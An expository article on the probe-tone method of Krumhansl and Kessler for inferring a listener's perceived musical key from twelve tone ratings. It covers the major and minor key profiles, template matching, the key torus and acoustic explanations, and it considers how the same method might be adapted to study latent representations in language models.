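# Can the Probe-Tone Method of Music Psychology Reveal a Language Model's Concepts?

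## What would it mean to use the probe-tone method on a language model?

The probe-tone method is a procedure from music psychology for finding out which key a listener hears in a passage of music. Krumhansl and Shepard (1979) introduced it in *Quantification of the Hierarchy of Tonal Functions Within a Diatonic Context*. In the version that Krumhansl and Kessler (1982) used in *Tracing the Dynamic Changes in Perceived Tonal Organization*, a listener hears a short context, such as the chords F major, G major and C major, each lasting half a second. After a second of silence, a single tone sounds for half a second. The listener then has four seconds to rate how well the tone fits with the chords in a musical sense, from 1 ("fits poorly") to 7 ("fits well"). This is repeated with the same chords and a different tone until the listener has rated all twelve tones of the octave.

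The experimenters work out the key of the chords from the pattern of the twelve numbers, without ever asking the listeners what it was. Nine of the ten students in that experiment had never studied music theory, although on average they had taken almost eleven years of instrument or singing lessons.

A language model can also rate things on a scale from 1 to 7. So a researcher could give it a passage, ask how well each item in a fixed set fits the passage, and try to infer from the ratings what the model has gathered from the text. The question is whether that inference would be sound, and in particular whether the ratings would reveal anything about the model's internal representations. Outsiders can study only the behaviour of many leading models, because the companies do not release the weights. A rating test that proved accurate on open models might then be useful on closed ones.

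No published study appears to have applied the full probe-tone method to a language model. *From Bach to the Beatles* (2017) comes closest. It studies a neural network trained on music and uses the network's predictions, rather than ratings, to measure how well each tone fits.

### Tones, scales and keys

A tone's pitch depends on its frequency, the number of vibrations per second. If one tone vibrates twice as fast as another, the two are an octave apart, and many listeners hear them as the same note at different heights. Psychologists call this octave equivalence, and musicians give both tones the same name. Western music divides the octave into twelve equal steps, each multiplying the frequency by the twelfth root of two, or about 1.06. If we ignore differences of octave, there are only twelve tones to ask about: C, C♯, D, D♯, E, F, F♯, G, G♯, A, A♯ and B.

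Most pieces mainly use seven of the twelve tones, which form a scale. The white keys of a piano, starting from C, give the C major scale, and the same pattern of steps from any other tone gives another major scale. Minor scales have a different pattern, in which the third tone is one step lower. One tone of the scale, the tonic, is the centre of the piece, and a melody sounds finished when it ends there. A key is a tonic together with a major or minor scale. Twelve tonics and two kinds of scale make 24 keys.

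The tonal hierarchy is the ranking of the twelve tones by their stability in a key. The tonic ranks highest, followed by the third and fifth tones of the scale (E and G in C major), which complete the tonic triad, then the other four tones of the scale, and last the five tones outside it. Listeners' ratings follow this ranking even when tones that are close in pitch are far apart in the hierarchy. For example, C and C♯ are neighbours on the keyboard, but *A Comparison of Human and Computational Melody Prediction Through Familiarity and Expertise* reports average ratings of 6.35 for C and 2.23 for C♯ in a C major context.

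A tone's rank depends on the key, not on its sound. Sankaran, Thompson and colleagues (2018) used this fact to design the experiment in *Decoding the dynamic representation of musical pitch from human brain activity*. After chords in C major, the tones C and G belong to the key and C♯ and F♯ do not. After chords in F♯ major, the same four tones swap roles, though they are physically identical. A rating of how well a tone fits therefore gives information about the key. Twelve ratings give much more information than one, since a single tone such as C belongs to the tonic triad of six keys. *The role of duration and frequency of occurrence in perceived pitch structure* (Lantz, Cui and Cuddy, 2020) calls the full set of twelve the probe-tone profile of a context. It also notes that the knowledge behind the profile seems to be in place by age five or six, without formal training.

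### Tokens, hidden states and two kinds of probe

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) identifies this prediction task as the primary objective of the model's training. A researcher can therefore get a number for an item in two ways. The first is a token probability, which is the probability the model assigns to the item as a continuation of the text. The second is a prompted rating, which is a digit the model gives in answer to a question.

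The two are easy to confuse, because a prompted rating can itself come out of probabilities. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, do not take whichever digit the model happens to produce. They average the digits from 0 to 9, each weighted by its probability *p*(*d*):

$$r = \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot p(d)$$

A model that hesitates evenly between 6 and 7 thus scores 6.5. It is still a prompted rating, since a question came first.

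A language model turns incoming text into outgoing probabilities through a stack of successive layers. At each layer, the model has a hidden state for every token, which is a long list of numbers called activations. Llama-3.1-8B, one of eight models that Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) examined in *From Associations to Activations*, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state.

Researchers often read these lists with a linear probe, a simple classifier or direction fitted to the activations. To make one for happiness, Martorell and Bianchi had a model answer neutral questions happily and sadly, and averaged the hidden states under each instruction. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction *v*. The probe score of a hidden state *h* is the product *h* · *v*, which is higher the further *h* lies towards the happy side. In steering, researchers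 add a multiple of *v* to the hidden states while the model is running and look at how its output changes.

"Probe" has two unrelated meanings here. A probe tone is a stimulus that a listener rates, and its counterpart in a test of a language model could be called a probe item. A linear probe is a tool for reading a model's activations and is not part of the model's input. The two are easy to confuse in research on music models. For example, *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable* (2026) involves no tone ratings, but it describes linear probes that read the key of a chorale from a model's activations. Their accuracy reaches 65.5% by layer 15, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 keys present.

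Comparing ratings with hidden states raises a practical difficulty: a dozen ratings and 4,096 activations have no units in common. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gets round it by comparing similarities. The researcher computes how similar each pair of items is according to the model's answers, which gives a table *S*<sup>beh</sup>, does the same with the hidden states at some layer to get *S*<sup>hid</sup>, and correlates the two tables over all pairs of items *i* and *j*:

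$$r = \mathrm{corr}\left(\{S^{\mathrm{beh}}(i,j)\}_{i<j},\ \{S^{\mathrm{hid}}(i,j)\}_{i<j}\right)$$

Twelve items form 66 pairs. *Representational geometry*, which explains the technique for brain research, notes that it is convenient mainly because it doesn't require matching individual units between the two systems.

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) turns a table of similarities into a map, with similar items close together. Ku and colleagues report that when people and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, rated the similarity of pairs of tones, MDS arranged the tones along a helix in both cases. Pitch rises along the helix, which coils so that tones an octave apart are near each other.

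### The analogy, part by part

The helix shows that a text-trained model can have orderly knowledge about tones. It did not come from a probe-tone experiment, because no music came before the pairs, so the model had no key to pick up. The method needs all of the following parts.

| Probe-tone experiment | Test of a language model |
|---|---|
| Context: a scale, a chord or several chords | Prompt: a passage of text |
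| Probe tones: the twelve tones of the octave | Probe items: a fixed set, the same after every prompt |
| Rating of how well the tone fits | Prompted rating of the item, or its token probability |
| Profile: the twelve ratings | Vector with one number per item |
| Template: the profile for a known key | Profile from prompts whose latent state is known |
| The key the listener hears | Latent state: what the model has inferred from the prompt |

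Suppose the prompt is a page of dialogue set in a hospital, though no one in it names the place. The probe items are twelve objects (a bandage, a ladle, a gavel and so on), and the model rates how well each would fit the scene. The researcher compares this profile of ratings with templates from other passages set in hospitals, restaurant kitchens and courtrooms. If the profile most resembles the hospital template, the researcher concludes that the model has represented the scene as a hospital.

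The musical experiment has an advantage that the example lacks, because its twelve tones cover the whole octave and nobody had to choose which ones to test. Krumhansl and Kessler even built each tone from five sine waves an octave apart, which left it with no definite height, so only twelve possibilities remained. A researcher who picks twelve objects may pick badly, and different objects might lead to a different conclusion. Schiekiera and colleagues found a fixed set of candidates valuable when they compared models' word associations with hidden states, but they caution that their results depend on how they constructed the sets.

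All major keys share one pattern, shifted up or down, so a good profile for C major supplies the templates for the other eleven. Settings such as a courtroom and a hospital are not related in this way, so each latent state in a language test would need its own template. The researcher would also need an independent way to know that the template passages have the state in question, as music theory provides for keys.

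In other respects, the model is easier to study than a listener. Researchers can present each item in a fresh conversation, so earlier trials can't influence its answer, while a listener hears the trials one after another. Researchers can also inspect the model's hidden states, at least where the weights are public, but a psychologist who infers a key from a listener's ratings has no such direct way to check.

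### Rating items and rating oneself

The listener rates each tone and does not report on his or her own mind, for example by saying "I hear C major". The listener need not even know that the experimenter is looking for a key. These features of the task are easy to lose when adapting the method to a language model. A faithful counterpart asks the model how well the bandage fits the scene, not what it thinks the scene is or how confident or cheerful it feels.

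Much of the work on numerical ratings from language models has the models report on themselves rather than rate items. Martorell and Bianchi, for example, had models rate "how happy you are right now". The success or failure of such self-reports would not automatically be evidence about ratings of items.

Some cases are borderline. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) gives models instructions written for human raters, including the statement "I relate this word with human emotion." The model rates its agreement from 1 to 7 for each word. This task belongs with ratings of items, even though the statement is grammatically about the rater, because the word changes from one rating to the next and the researchers want to learn about the words' meanings. It differs from the probe-tone method in other ways: the question names the quality under study, no context precedes the words, and the model rates a whole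 list in one answer, so earlier ratings could influence later ones.

Indirect questions are attractive partly because direct ones can produce guarded answers. Ku and colleagues describe a word-association test in which GPT-4 often linked the name Julia with "home", "parent" and "wedding", and Ben with "office", "management" and "salary". When asked directly whether women are poor at management, GPT-4 produced a warning against stereotyping. The answers alone cannot establish whether the direct or the indirect ones are closer to what the model represents.

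### Four levels of transfer

Saying that the method "transfers" to language models could mean four things, listed from easiest to hardest to show: the profiles are repeatable, they identify the latent state, they match the model's activations, or changing those activations changes the profile as predicted.

A model set to give its most probable answer should return much the same number every time it gets the same prompt, so repeating the prompt is a weak test of repeatability. A more useful test changes things that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the question, the order of the items or the passage chosen to convey a given state. If the profile changes as much with the wording as with the scene, researchers can't interpret it.

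Identification requires the researcher to use a profile to pick the right latent state from several, in passages that were not used to make the templates. The researcher compares the new profile *p* with the template *t<sub>k</sub>* of each state *k*, chooses the state for which corr(*p*, *t<sub>k</sub>*) is highest, and counts how often the choice is correct. A good score would make the ratings useful, but it would not show how the model produced them. For example, the passage might contain the word "nurse", which often occurs with "bandage" in text. The model could then give the right ratings even if it represented no scene at all.

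To test whether the profiles match the model's activations, the researcher has to examine its hidden states. A linear probe might show that the hidden states at the end of the passage distinguish hospitals from kitchens, and that the profiles go wrong on the same passages as the linear probe does. Or RSA might show that items with similar ratings have similar hidden states. Sankaran and colleagues did something similar with human listeners. They recorded the magnetic fields of trained musicians' brains and trained a classifier to tell the responses to different tones apart. The differences between responses followed the tonal hierarchy, and models based on the sound of the tones explained little. The classifier could also distinguish two physically identical tones heard in different keys, though its accuracy peaked at 58%, where chance is 50%. The study covered four of the twelve tones.

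A match of this kind is still a correlation. The model might have a readable representation of the hospital but compute its ratings from something else. Ku and colleagues make the general point that finding a pattern in activations cannot show that the model uses it, and Schiekiera and colleagues list changing the activations directly as a next step for their own research. Here that would mean steering the hidden states from "hospital" towards "kitchen", leaving the text as it is, and asking for the ratings again. If the ratings depend on the representation, the ladle's rating should rise and the bandage's should fall by roughly the amounts that the kitchen template implies, and random changes of equal size should not have the same effect. A dozen ratings are more useful than one here, because an intervention that merely pushes the model towards higher numbers could look successful on the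 ladle's rating alone, but it would raise the bandage's rating too.

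## How do twelve ratings reveal a key that no listener names?

The overall shape of a profile can identify a key, but only if we already know what shape each key produces. Two experiments, in 1979 and 1982, supplied those shapes.

In the earlier study, Krumhansl and Shepard played Stanford students the first seven tones of a C major scale, either rising towards middle C or falling towards the C above it. They then played one of the thirteen tones from middle C to the C above, and the students rated from 1 to 7 how well it completed the scale. Three factors explained the ratings: the tone's distance in pitch from the scale, octave equivalence, which raised the ratings of both Cs, and the tonal hierarchy, which was clearest among students with musical training.

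Listeners could rate a tone highly just because its pitch was close to the end of the scale. This makes the key harder to find from the ratings, because a key does not depend on how high or low a tone is. The experiment also covered only C major, so it could not show how the profiles of different keys compare.

### Ten listeners and twelve contexts

Krumhansl and Kessler dealt with both problems three years later. They used tones that sounded in five octaves at once, which largely removed the effect of distance. They also used twelve contexts instead of one scale. Two were scales, one major and one minor. Four were single chords: major, minor, diminished (such as B, D and F) and dominant seventh (such as G, B, D and F). The other six were cadences, short sequences of chords that close a phrase, three in major and three in minor.

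Twelve contexts and twelve tones make 144 combinations. Each of the ten listeners rated every combination four times, twice with the context at each of two pitch levels. That comes to 576 ratings per person, over two sessions that took about two and a half hours in all.

The individual ratings were noisy. When a listener rated the same combinations twice, the two sets of ratings correlated only .492 on average. The average correlation between different listeners was higher, at .585, because Krumhansl and Kessler averaged each listener's two sets before comparing listeners, which cancels some of the noise. By the Spearman–Brown formula, two such averages from the same person should correlate about .66. The correlation between different people was not far below that, which suggests that they differed little in what they heard.

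Krumhansl and Kessler looked for clusters of listeners with similar musical backgrounds, found none, and averaged the ten listeners' ratings. The averaged profiles were much steadier. Profiles for the same context at two pitch levels correlated .839 after the experimenters shifted one to line up with the other. The clean profile therefore comes from averaging across the group, and twelve ratings from one person on one occasion may look much rougher.

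### The major and minor profiles

To make a template for major keys, Krumhansl and Kessler needed contexts that established a key similarly. The profiles for the major chord and the three major cadences correlated strongly, at .896 on average. The profile for the major scale correlated less strongly with them (.796), so they left it out and averaged the other four. They did the same for minor keys, where the chord and cadence profiles had an average correlation of .910 and the scale profile correlated with them at .727.

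Their article shows the two results only as a graph. Gotham and Cheston (2021), in *Key Profiles*, list the values as part of a software library for analysing music. With C as the tonic, they are:

| Tone | Major profile | Minor profile |
|---|---|---|
| C | 6.35 | 6.33 |
| C♯ | 2.23 | 2.68 |
| D | 3.48 | 3.52 |
| D♯ | 2.33 | 5.38 |
| E | 4.38 | 2.60 |
| F | 4.09 | 3.53 |
| F♯ | 2.52 | 2.54 |
| G | 5.19 | 4.75 |
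| G♯ | 2.39 | 3.98 |
| A | 3.66 | 2.69 |
| A♯ | 2.29 | 3.34 |
| B | 2.88 | 3.17 |

The major profile follows the tonal hierarchy exactly. The lowest-rated tone in the scale, B at 2.88, is above the highest-rated tone outside it, F♯ at 2.52. The minor profile follows the hierarchy less closely. The third tone of the scale (D♯, which musicians would write as E♭ here) has a higher rating than the fifth, and A♯ has a higher rating than B, although Krumhansl and Kessler counted B, not A♯, as part of the scale. Minor scales come in several forms, and some contain A♯ instead of B.

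### From a profile to a key

Suppose a group of listeners hears an unfamiliar passage and rates the twelve tones. The researcher first shifts the two profiles to every tonic, which gives 24 templates. The one for G major, for example, has 6.35 on G, 2.23 on G♯, 3.48 on A and so on round the octave. Number the tones from 0 for C to 11 for B, and let *M*<sub>j</sub> be the major profile's value *j* steps above the tonic. The template for the major key with tonic *k* then has this value for tone *i*:

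$$t_k(i) = M_{(i-k)\ \mathrm{mod}\ 12}$$

The same shift gives the twelve minor templates. Next, the researcher correlates the new profile *p* with each template:

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_i \left(p(i)-\bar{p}\right)\left(t_k(i)-\bar{t}\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_i \left(p(i)-\bar{p}\right)^2\ \sum_i \left(t_k(i)-\bar{t}\right)^2}}$$

The best match is the key with the highest correlation. The formula subtracts each set's average and divides by its spread, so only the relative pattern of the ratings affects the result. A listener who rates every tone 4 or lower and one who rates every tone 4 or higher can therefore match the same key.

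To see how this works, suppose the new ratings are the major profile itself. They correlate perfectly with the C major template, but the G major template is also a fairly good match. G and C are above average in both templates, and the five black keys of the piano are below average in both. The match is weakened mainly by F, which has 4.09 in C major and 2.29 in G major, and B, which has 2.88 and 4.38. Each is above average in one template and below average in the other. The top of the fraction is 11.31 and the bottom is 19.15, so the correlation is .591.

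For F♯ major, almost every term in the sum is negative, because the stable tones of one key are unstable in the other. C, for example, has 6.35 in C major but only 2.52 in F♯ major. The top of the fraction is −13.07 and the correlation is −.683. The remaining major keys fall in between:

| Major key compared with C major | Steps round the circle of fifths | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| G or F | 1 | .59 |
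| D or B♭ | 2 | .04 |
| A or E♭ | 3 | −.10 |
| E or A♭ | 4 | −.19 |
| B or D♭ | 5 | −.50 |
| F♯ | 6 | −.68 |

Musicians use the circle of fifths to arrange keys by how closely they are related. Each step moves the tonic by a fifth, or seven of the octave's twelve semitones, and changes one tone of the scale. C major and G major share six of their seven tones, while C major and F♯ major share only two. The correlations fall with each step away from a key until the opposite side of the circle, although the listeners never compared two keys.

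Some minor keys are also close to C major. A minor, its relative minor, has largely the same scale and correlates .65 with C major. E minor correlates .54, and C minor, the parallel minor on the same tonic, correlates .51. So if noise in the ratings leads to the wrong key for a passage in C major, that key is likely to be A minor, G major or F major. Getting F♯ major would take a great deal of noise.

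### A map of the keys

Krumhansl and Kessler used multidimensional scaling (MDS) to turn the correlations between the 24 templates, 276 pairs in all, into a map. In two dimensions, D minor was the minor key nearest to C major. This position was a compromise between A minor and C minor, which both belong close to C major but lie three steps apart on the circle of fifths. Krumhansl and Kessler rejected the two-dimensional map because D minor correlates only .24 with C major.

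A map with four dimensions fit nearly perfectly, with a stress of .017. Stress measures the mismatch between distances on the map and the original similarities, and 0 means a perfect fit. In the first two dimensions, the keys lie on a circle in the order of the circle of fifths. In the other two, they lie on a second circle, where every major key has its relative minor on one side and its parallel minor on the other.

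A position on each of two circles defines a point on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Krumhansl and Kessler preferred to draw the torus flat, as a rectangle whose left edge joins its right and whose top joins its bottom. A line through the twelve major keys in order of fifths wraps round the torus three times before it meets itself, and a parallel line runs through the minor keys.

The correlations already find the key, so the torus isn't needed for that. Yust explains in *Probing Questions about Keys* that Krumhansl later noticed that a Fourier analysis of the profiles yields the same map without MDS. Twelve numbers arranged in a circle can be written as a sum of waves that complete from one to six whole cycles on the way round. In the major profile, the five-cycle wave accounts for about 63% of the variation and the three-cycle wave for about 20%.

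These waves explain both circles. Shifting the profile by a fifth (seven steps) moves the five-cycle wave through 7 × 5/12 cycles, or 2 11/12, leaving it a twelfth of a cycle from where it began. Keys a fifth apart are therefore neighbours on the first circle. Shifting the profile by four steps moves the three-cycle wave through exactly one cycle, so C major, E major and A♭ major coincide on the second circle, as they did in the MDS solution. In Yust's account of key finding, the position of the five-cycle wave determines the scale, and the three-cycle or two-cycle wave distinguishes major from minor.

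The analysis also shows that only part of the map's regularity comes from the listeners. Krumhansl and Kessler made all 24 profiles by shifting one major and one minor profile, which guarantees that the major keys are evenly spaced on circles whatever the ratings are. The ratings determine which circles appear and how the minor keys line up with the major ones. If listeners had rated the tones only by pitch height, C major and C♯ major would have been neighbours.

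Single chords also have positions on the map. The C major chord falls close to the key of C major but slightly towards F major and F minor, where composers use the same chord to lead back to the tonic. The dominant seventh on G falls between C major and G major. Template matching can therefore show ambiguity between keys as well as a single best match. However, the result for the C major chord is partly circular, because the ratings for major chords were used to make the major template.

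### Following a change of key

A fairer test uses contexts that played no part in making the templates. Krumhansl and Kessler's second experiment had fourteen listeners and ten sequences of nine chords. The listeners first heard only the opening chord of each sequence, followed by a tone to rate, until they had rated all twelve tones. They then did the same with the first two chords, the first three, and so on up to all nine, so each profile reflects only the chords up to that point. The experimenters moved the sequences to a different pitch level from trial to trial.

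Eight of the ten sequences changed key. One ran F, G, C, A minor, E minor, B minor, E minor, D, G. Its first three chords are a cadence in C major. The fifth chord belongs to both C major and G major, the sixth to G major but not C major, and the last three are a cadence in G major. Krumhansl and Kessler correlated the profile after each chord with the templates from their first experiment.

A high correlation with C major might just reflect the last chord heard. To check this, the study used how strongly each chord suggests the key on its own as a baseline. In the two sequences that stayed in one key, the correlation with that key tended to increase as the sequence progressed. It was above the baseline after every chord except the tonic chord, which suggests the key just as strongly by itself. So the listeners were combining information from several chords, although the last one still had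 its own effect on the ratings.

When the music moved to a closely related key, such as from C major to G major, the new key rose above the baseline as soon as listeners heard a chord that belonged only to it, before the closing cadence. The old key weakened but did not disappear. In moves to more distant keys, the old key dropped sharply, but the new one stayed below the baseline until the seventh chord, as if listeners were resisting the change. In one sequence, from C minor to C♯ minor, the profiles took the longer path around the torus.

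The tracking of key changes is probably the best evidence that the profiles reveal something about the listener. The templates came from other people and mostly from other contexts, yet they tracked a change of key chord by chord. They also showed listeners' resistance to distant keys, which the last chord alone would not predict.

### Finding a key without a listener

The Krumhansl-Schmuckler algorithm, which Krumhansl published in 1990, applies these templates to a musical score. It adds up how long each of the twelve tones sounds in the piece, treats the twelve totals as ratings, correlates them with each of the 24 templates and returns the key whose template has the highest correlation. *Computational Features for Symbolic Melody Analysis* (Whyatt and Harrison, 2026) still describes it as the standard approach to inferring a melody's key.

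The first line of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" in C major is C C G G A A G, with the last note twice as long as the others. C therefore sounds for two beats, A for two and G for four. These totals correlate .68 with C major and .67 with G major, so the algorithm narrowly picks the right key. The next line is F F E E D D C, again with a long last note. After both lines, the correlation with C major is .96, and the next highest is .68, with G major. Much of the difference comes from the F, which is in the C major scale but not the G major scale.

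One of Whyatt and Harrison's features is "tonal clarity", the ratio of the highest correlation to the second highest. They use it to measure how distinctly listeners are likely to hear the tonic. For the tune above, it rises from 1.02 after one line to 1.42 after two.

The algorithm makes the kinds of errors one would expect from the table of correlations. In one of Yust's examples, a Bach chorale in E minor best matches G major, its relative major. The opening theme of Bach's fugue in F♯ minor is harder because it is short and uses many tones from outside the scale. Correlation gives E major, while measuring the distance between the two sets of numbers gives the right key. Yust attributes the error to the major profile's slightly stronger five-cycle wave, which favours major keys when the other waves cancel out.

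The totals also discard the order of the tones, even though experiments show that order affects which key people hear. Temperley (1999), in *What's Key for Key?*, proposed several changes to the algorithm, including dividing the piece into short segments and recording only whether each tone is present in a segment, instead of adding up durations. He also added a penalty for changing key between segments, so that the estimated key can change during the piece but doesn't change too often.

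The algorithm's success supports the idea that a key can be found by matching tones against stored hierarchies. But it also means that a tally of the tones in a passage can produce a profile that matches the right template. A correct match therefore does not establish that the source of the twelve numbers has represented a key. That requires further evidence, such as the chord-by-chord comparison with a baseline.

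### What the inference depends on

Researchers can infer the key because the twelve tones form a complete set of items, keys are rotations of one another, and passages in known keys provide templates.

Krumhansl and Shepard in effect tested whether twelve tones are enough. In their second experiment, they added quarter tones, which lie halfway between neighbouring tones. Listeners rated each quarter tone close to the average of its two neighbours' ratings, probably because they could not tell quarter tones from ordinary ones, so a finer set would have added almost nothing. Using fewer than twelve tones would have lost information. Without F and B, for example, the correlation between the C major and G major templates would rise from .59 to .71, making the two keys easier to confuse.

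Because the two templates can be rotated to other keys, they required only 96 combinations of eight contexts and twelve tones. Testing the same contexts in every key would have required 1,152. Rotation assumes that listeners treat a passage as equivalent when it moves to another pitch level, and the correlation of .839 across two levels supports this. Composers also seem to treat the keys alike. Gotham and Cheston's collection includes Quinn and White's counts of how often each tone occurs in pieces in each of the twelve major keys, and the tonic's share is always between 16.6% and 17.5%.

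The known cases come from music theory, which assigns a key to a cadence before anyone rates a tone. *The Tonic as Triad* (Parncutt, 2011) reports that early critics dismissed the profiles as a "trivial, uncritical quantification of conservative tonal music theory". They had a point about the ranking of the tones, which theorists had described long before. But the profiles also helped with questions on which theorists disagreed. Walter Piston considered a major key and its parallel minor practically identical, while Arnold Schoenberg thought the relative minor was closer. The profiles support Schoenberg's view, since a major key's profile has a correlation of .65 with that of its relative minor and .51 with that of its parallel minor.

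Templates from one kind of music may also fit another. Vuvan and Hughes (2021), in *Probe tone paradigm reveals less differentiated tonal hierarchies in rock music*, found that ratings for rock had a similar structure to those for classical music but varied less from tone to tone. The rock profile in Gotham and Cheston's collection correlates .92 with the 1982 major profile. Since correlation ignores the spread of the ratings, a flatter profile can still lead to the right key.

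The templates don't have to be precise, either. The same collection contains one that Craig Sapp made by hand, with 2 for the tonic and the fifth, 1 for the other tones of the scale and 0 for everything else. It correlates .93 with the listeners' major profile. So someone who knew only which tones belong to the scale and which two matter most could produce ratings that identify a major key. Identifying the correct key is not enough to show that the finer differences between the ratings mean anything.

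## What do listeners' ratings measure besides the key?

The profiles can find a key, but that doesn't settle why listeners rate the tones as they do. The usual explanation is that listeners hold the tonal hierarchy in long-term memory and compare each tone with it. *The Acquisition of Tonal Hierarchies in Western Music During School Years* (Mütze, Platz and Busch, 2025) traces this explanation to a 1982 study of children and adults by Carol Krumhansl and Frank Keil.

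A tone might get a high rating simply because it is close in pitch to the tones before it, shares harmonics with them, has just occurred several times, or makes a good ending. None of these explanations requires a stored hierarchy of tones, and some don't even require the listener to have found a key.

### Distance in pitch

In Krumhansl and Shepard's experiment with the C major scale, the effect of distance depended heavily on the listener. A cluster analysis of the ratings divided the listeners into three groups. Eight students who averaged 7.4 years of lessons rated the low C and the high C equally well, whether the scale had risen or fallen. Another eight, who averaged 5.5 years, all preferred the C that was nearer to the scale. For the remaining six, who averaged only 0.7 years, distance explained most of the variation in ratings, although they still slightly preferred tones of the scale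 to tones outside it.

One of those six responded only to distance, giving ratings that fell steadily from the nearest C to the farthest. Because the nearest test tone was always a C, the tonic received the highest rating after both rising and falling scales, as the tonal hierarchy predicts. Only the low rating for the other C revealed that this listener was judging by distance.

Distance may also have influenced the trained students. They gave fairly high ratings to D and B, the tonic's neighbours, which rank below E in the hierarchy. Only one person markedly preferred both E and G to the rest of the scale. This was a research assistant with 17 years of lessons and absolute pitch, the ability to name a tone without hearing a reference.

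The octave-spaced tones of 1982 largely removed this problem, but they did not show whether the hierarchy holds at every pitch level. Russo, Galembo and Cuddy tested this in *Evaluation of Perceived Tonality Across the Musical Pitch Range*, using sampled piano tones. Forty listeners, half of them highly trained, heard a four-note figure (do, mi, do, sol) and rated a probe tone in the same octave. The experiment covered fifteen overlapping octaves, from 19 to 4,709 Hz. Most of the profiles that matched the 1982 one came from trained listeners hearing the middle octaves. Below 55 Hz and above 2,489 Hz, few listeners in either group produced a match. A listener with a poor profile may therefore have the hierarchy but not hear the pitches clearly enough to apply it.

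### Similarity to the sounds just heard

A tone from an instrument contains its basic frequency and harmonics at two, three, four and more times that frequency. The third harmonic of C is a G. A G might seem to fit after a C, even to a listener with no knowledge of keys, because the C already contained part of its sound.

Milne, Laney and Sharp (2015), in *A spectral pitch class model of the probe tone data*, turned this idea into a model. They divide the octave into 1,200 steps and describe each sound by a vector with one entry per step, which estimates how many harmonics a listener would notice there. Higher harmonics count for less, and each one spreads over neighbouring steps to allow for imprecise hearing. The predicted fit between a context *x* and a probe tone *y* is the cosine similarity of their vectors:

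$$s(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j x_j\,y_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j x_j^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_j y_j^2}}$$

The result is 0 if the two sounds have no harmonics in common and 1 if their vectors have the same shape. The model contains no scales. It represents each of Krumhansl and Kessler's contexts by the tonic chord, which was the last chord the listeners heard.

Milne and colleagues compared many models on the 24 ratings that make up the major and minor profiles. They fitted each model to 22 ratings, predicted the other two, and repeated this until they had a prediction for every rating. These are some of the results:

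| What the model uses | Correlation of predictions with ratings |
|---|---|
| Overlap of harmonics with the tonic chord (best version) | .96 |
| A five-level hierarchy from music theory | .95 |
| How often each tone occurs in the experiment's chords | .84 |
| How often each tone occurs in existing music | .83 |
| Benchmark: 1 for tones of the tonic chord, 0 for the rest | .82 |
| Consonance of each tone with the tonic | .57 |

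The acoustic model and the theorist's hierarchy fit the ratings almost equally well. With 24 ratings, a correlation of .95 has a 95% confidence interval from .89 to .98, so these data can't show which fits better. The benchmark also matters, because knowing only which three tones form the tonic chord is enough for a correlation of .82. A model that scores slightly higher may not explain much more.

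But the acoustic explanation has a weakness. Krumhansl and Kessler's tones contained only octaves of the basic frequency, so their C and G had no harmonics in common. To apply the model, Milne and colleagues must assume either that the ear adds the missing harmonics or that listeners respond from long experience as though the harmonics were there. If listeners are responding from experience, their ratings partly reflect memory.

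Krumhansl and Shepard also tested the hierarchy without harmonics, in a second experiment that played pure sine tones to eight listeners. Five still gave the tonic the highest ratings and tended to prefer tones of the scale. The other three rated mainly by distance and showed no preference for scale tones. Krumhansl and Shepard tentatively concluded that harmonics help listeners to pick up the relations between tones but are probably not necessary.

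Similarity to the last chord also can't explain why listeners in the 1982 experiment on key changes combined information from several chords, but a gradually fading memory might. Milne and colleagues describe a model of such a memory that Marc Leman published in 2000. It simulates the ear with 40 frequency filters, detects repeating patterns in the simulated nerve signals, stores a decaying trace of the context and correlates this trace with the pattern for the probe tone. No part of the model represents a key. With a decay setting of five seconds, its output correlates .87 with the major profile and .84 with the minor one. A decaying trace of the sound can therefore produce a rough version of the profiles, but Milne and colleagues judge that the model probably predicts them no better than the benchmark does.

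The type of sound may explain why, oddly, the third tone of the scale has a higher rating than the fifth in the minor profile. Milne and colleagues mention later data suggesting that the order may reverse with ordinary harmonic tones.

### Pitches that are not in the chord

Another acoustic explanation is based on people's ability to hear a pitch whose fundamental frequency is absent, if the harmonics present fit it. In a chord of C, E and G, the E matches the third harmonic of a low A, and the G approximately matches its seventh. Listeners might therefore hear a faint A in the chord.

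In *Tone Profiles of Isolated Musical Chords*, Parncutt, Sattmann and colleagues looked for these missing fundamentals in nine kinds of three-tone chord. They had musicians rate how well a tone went with the chord before it and, in a separate experiment, whether the tone was in the chord. They analysed only the nine tones that were not in the chord, using four predictors. The acoustic predictor was whether the tone was a missing fundamental. The other three reflected familiarity with music: whether the tone belonged to the same scale as the chord, whether it was a fifth away from a chord tone, and whether it completed a common four-tone chord. All four predictors helped to explain ratings of how well the tone went with the chord, but only missing fundamentals and fifths helped to explain ratings of whether it was in the chord.

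Both experiments used the same kind of sounds, so the wording of the question affected what the ratings measured. Missing fundamentals had the largest effect overall, which seems to favour the acoustic explanation. But people who readily hear missing fundamentals in single tones were no more sensitive to them in chords. Parncutt and colleagues speculate that missing fundamentals influenced how Western music developed, and that modern listeners have learned the resulting patterns from the music.

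A better way to separate acoustics from learning is to use scales that nobody has learned. Hearne, Dean and Milne (2025), in *Acoustical and cultural explanations for contextual tonal stability*, report three experiments with familiar scales, unfamiliar scales and scales from a tuning that divides the octave into 22 steps. They played the tones of each scale in random order to remove other clues to the tonic. The overlap of harmonics strongly predicted the ratings for all the scales, and did so better than whether the probe tone had occurred in the context. For familiar scales, how often each tone occurs in existing music also independently predicted the ratings.

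This is the clearest evidence so far that both explanations are partly right. It also weakens the argument that predictable ratings imply a stored hierarchy. Western listeners have no stored hierarchy for an unfamiliar scale in a 22-step tuning, yet their ratings followed a predictable pattern.

### How often tones occur

The idea that listeners learn from a lifetime of music is compatible with a stored hierarchy, since it largely explains how people acquire one. Krumhansl herself proposed that the ratings reflect how often each tone of the scale occurs in music. Milne and colleagues object that this doesn't explain the particular shape of the profile. The explanation is circular, because composers favour tones that seem to fit, and those tones seem to fit because composers favour them. If nothing else were involved, a different musical history could have led to a completely different profile.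 A preference rooted in acoustics would explain why composers favoured certain tones in the first place.

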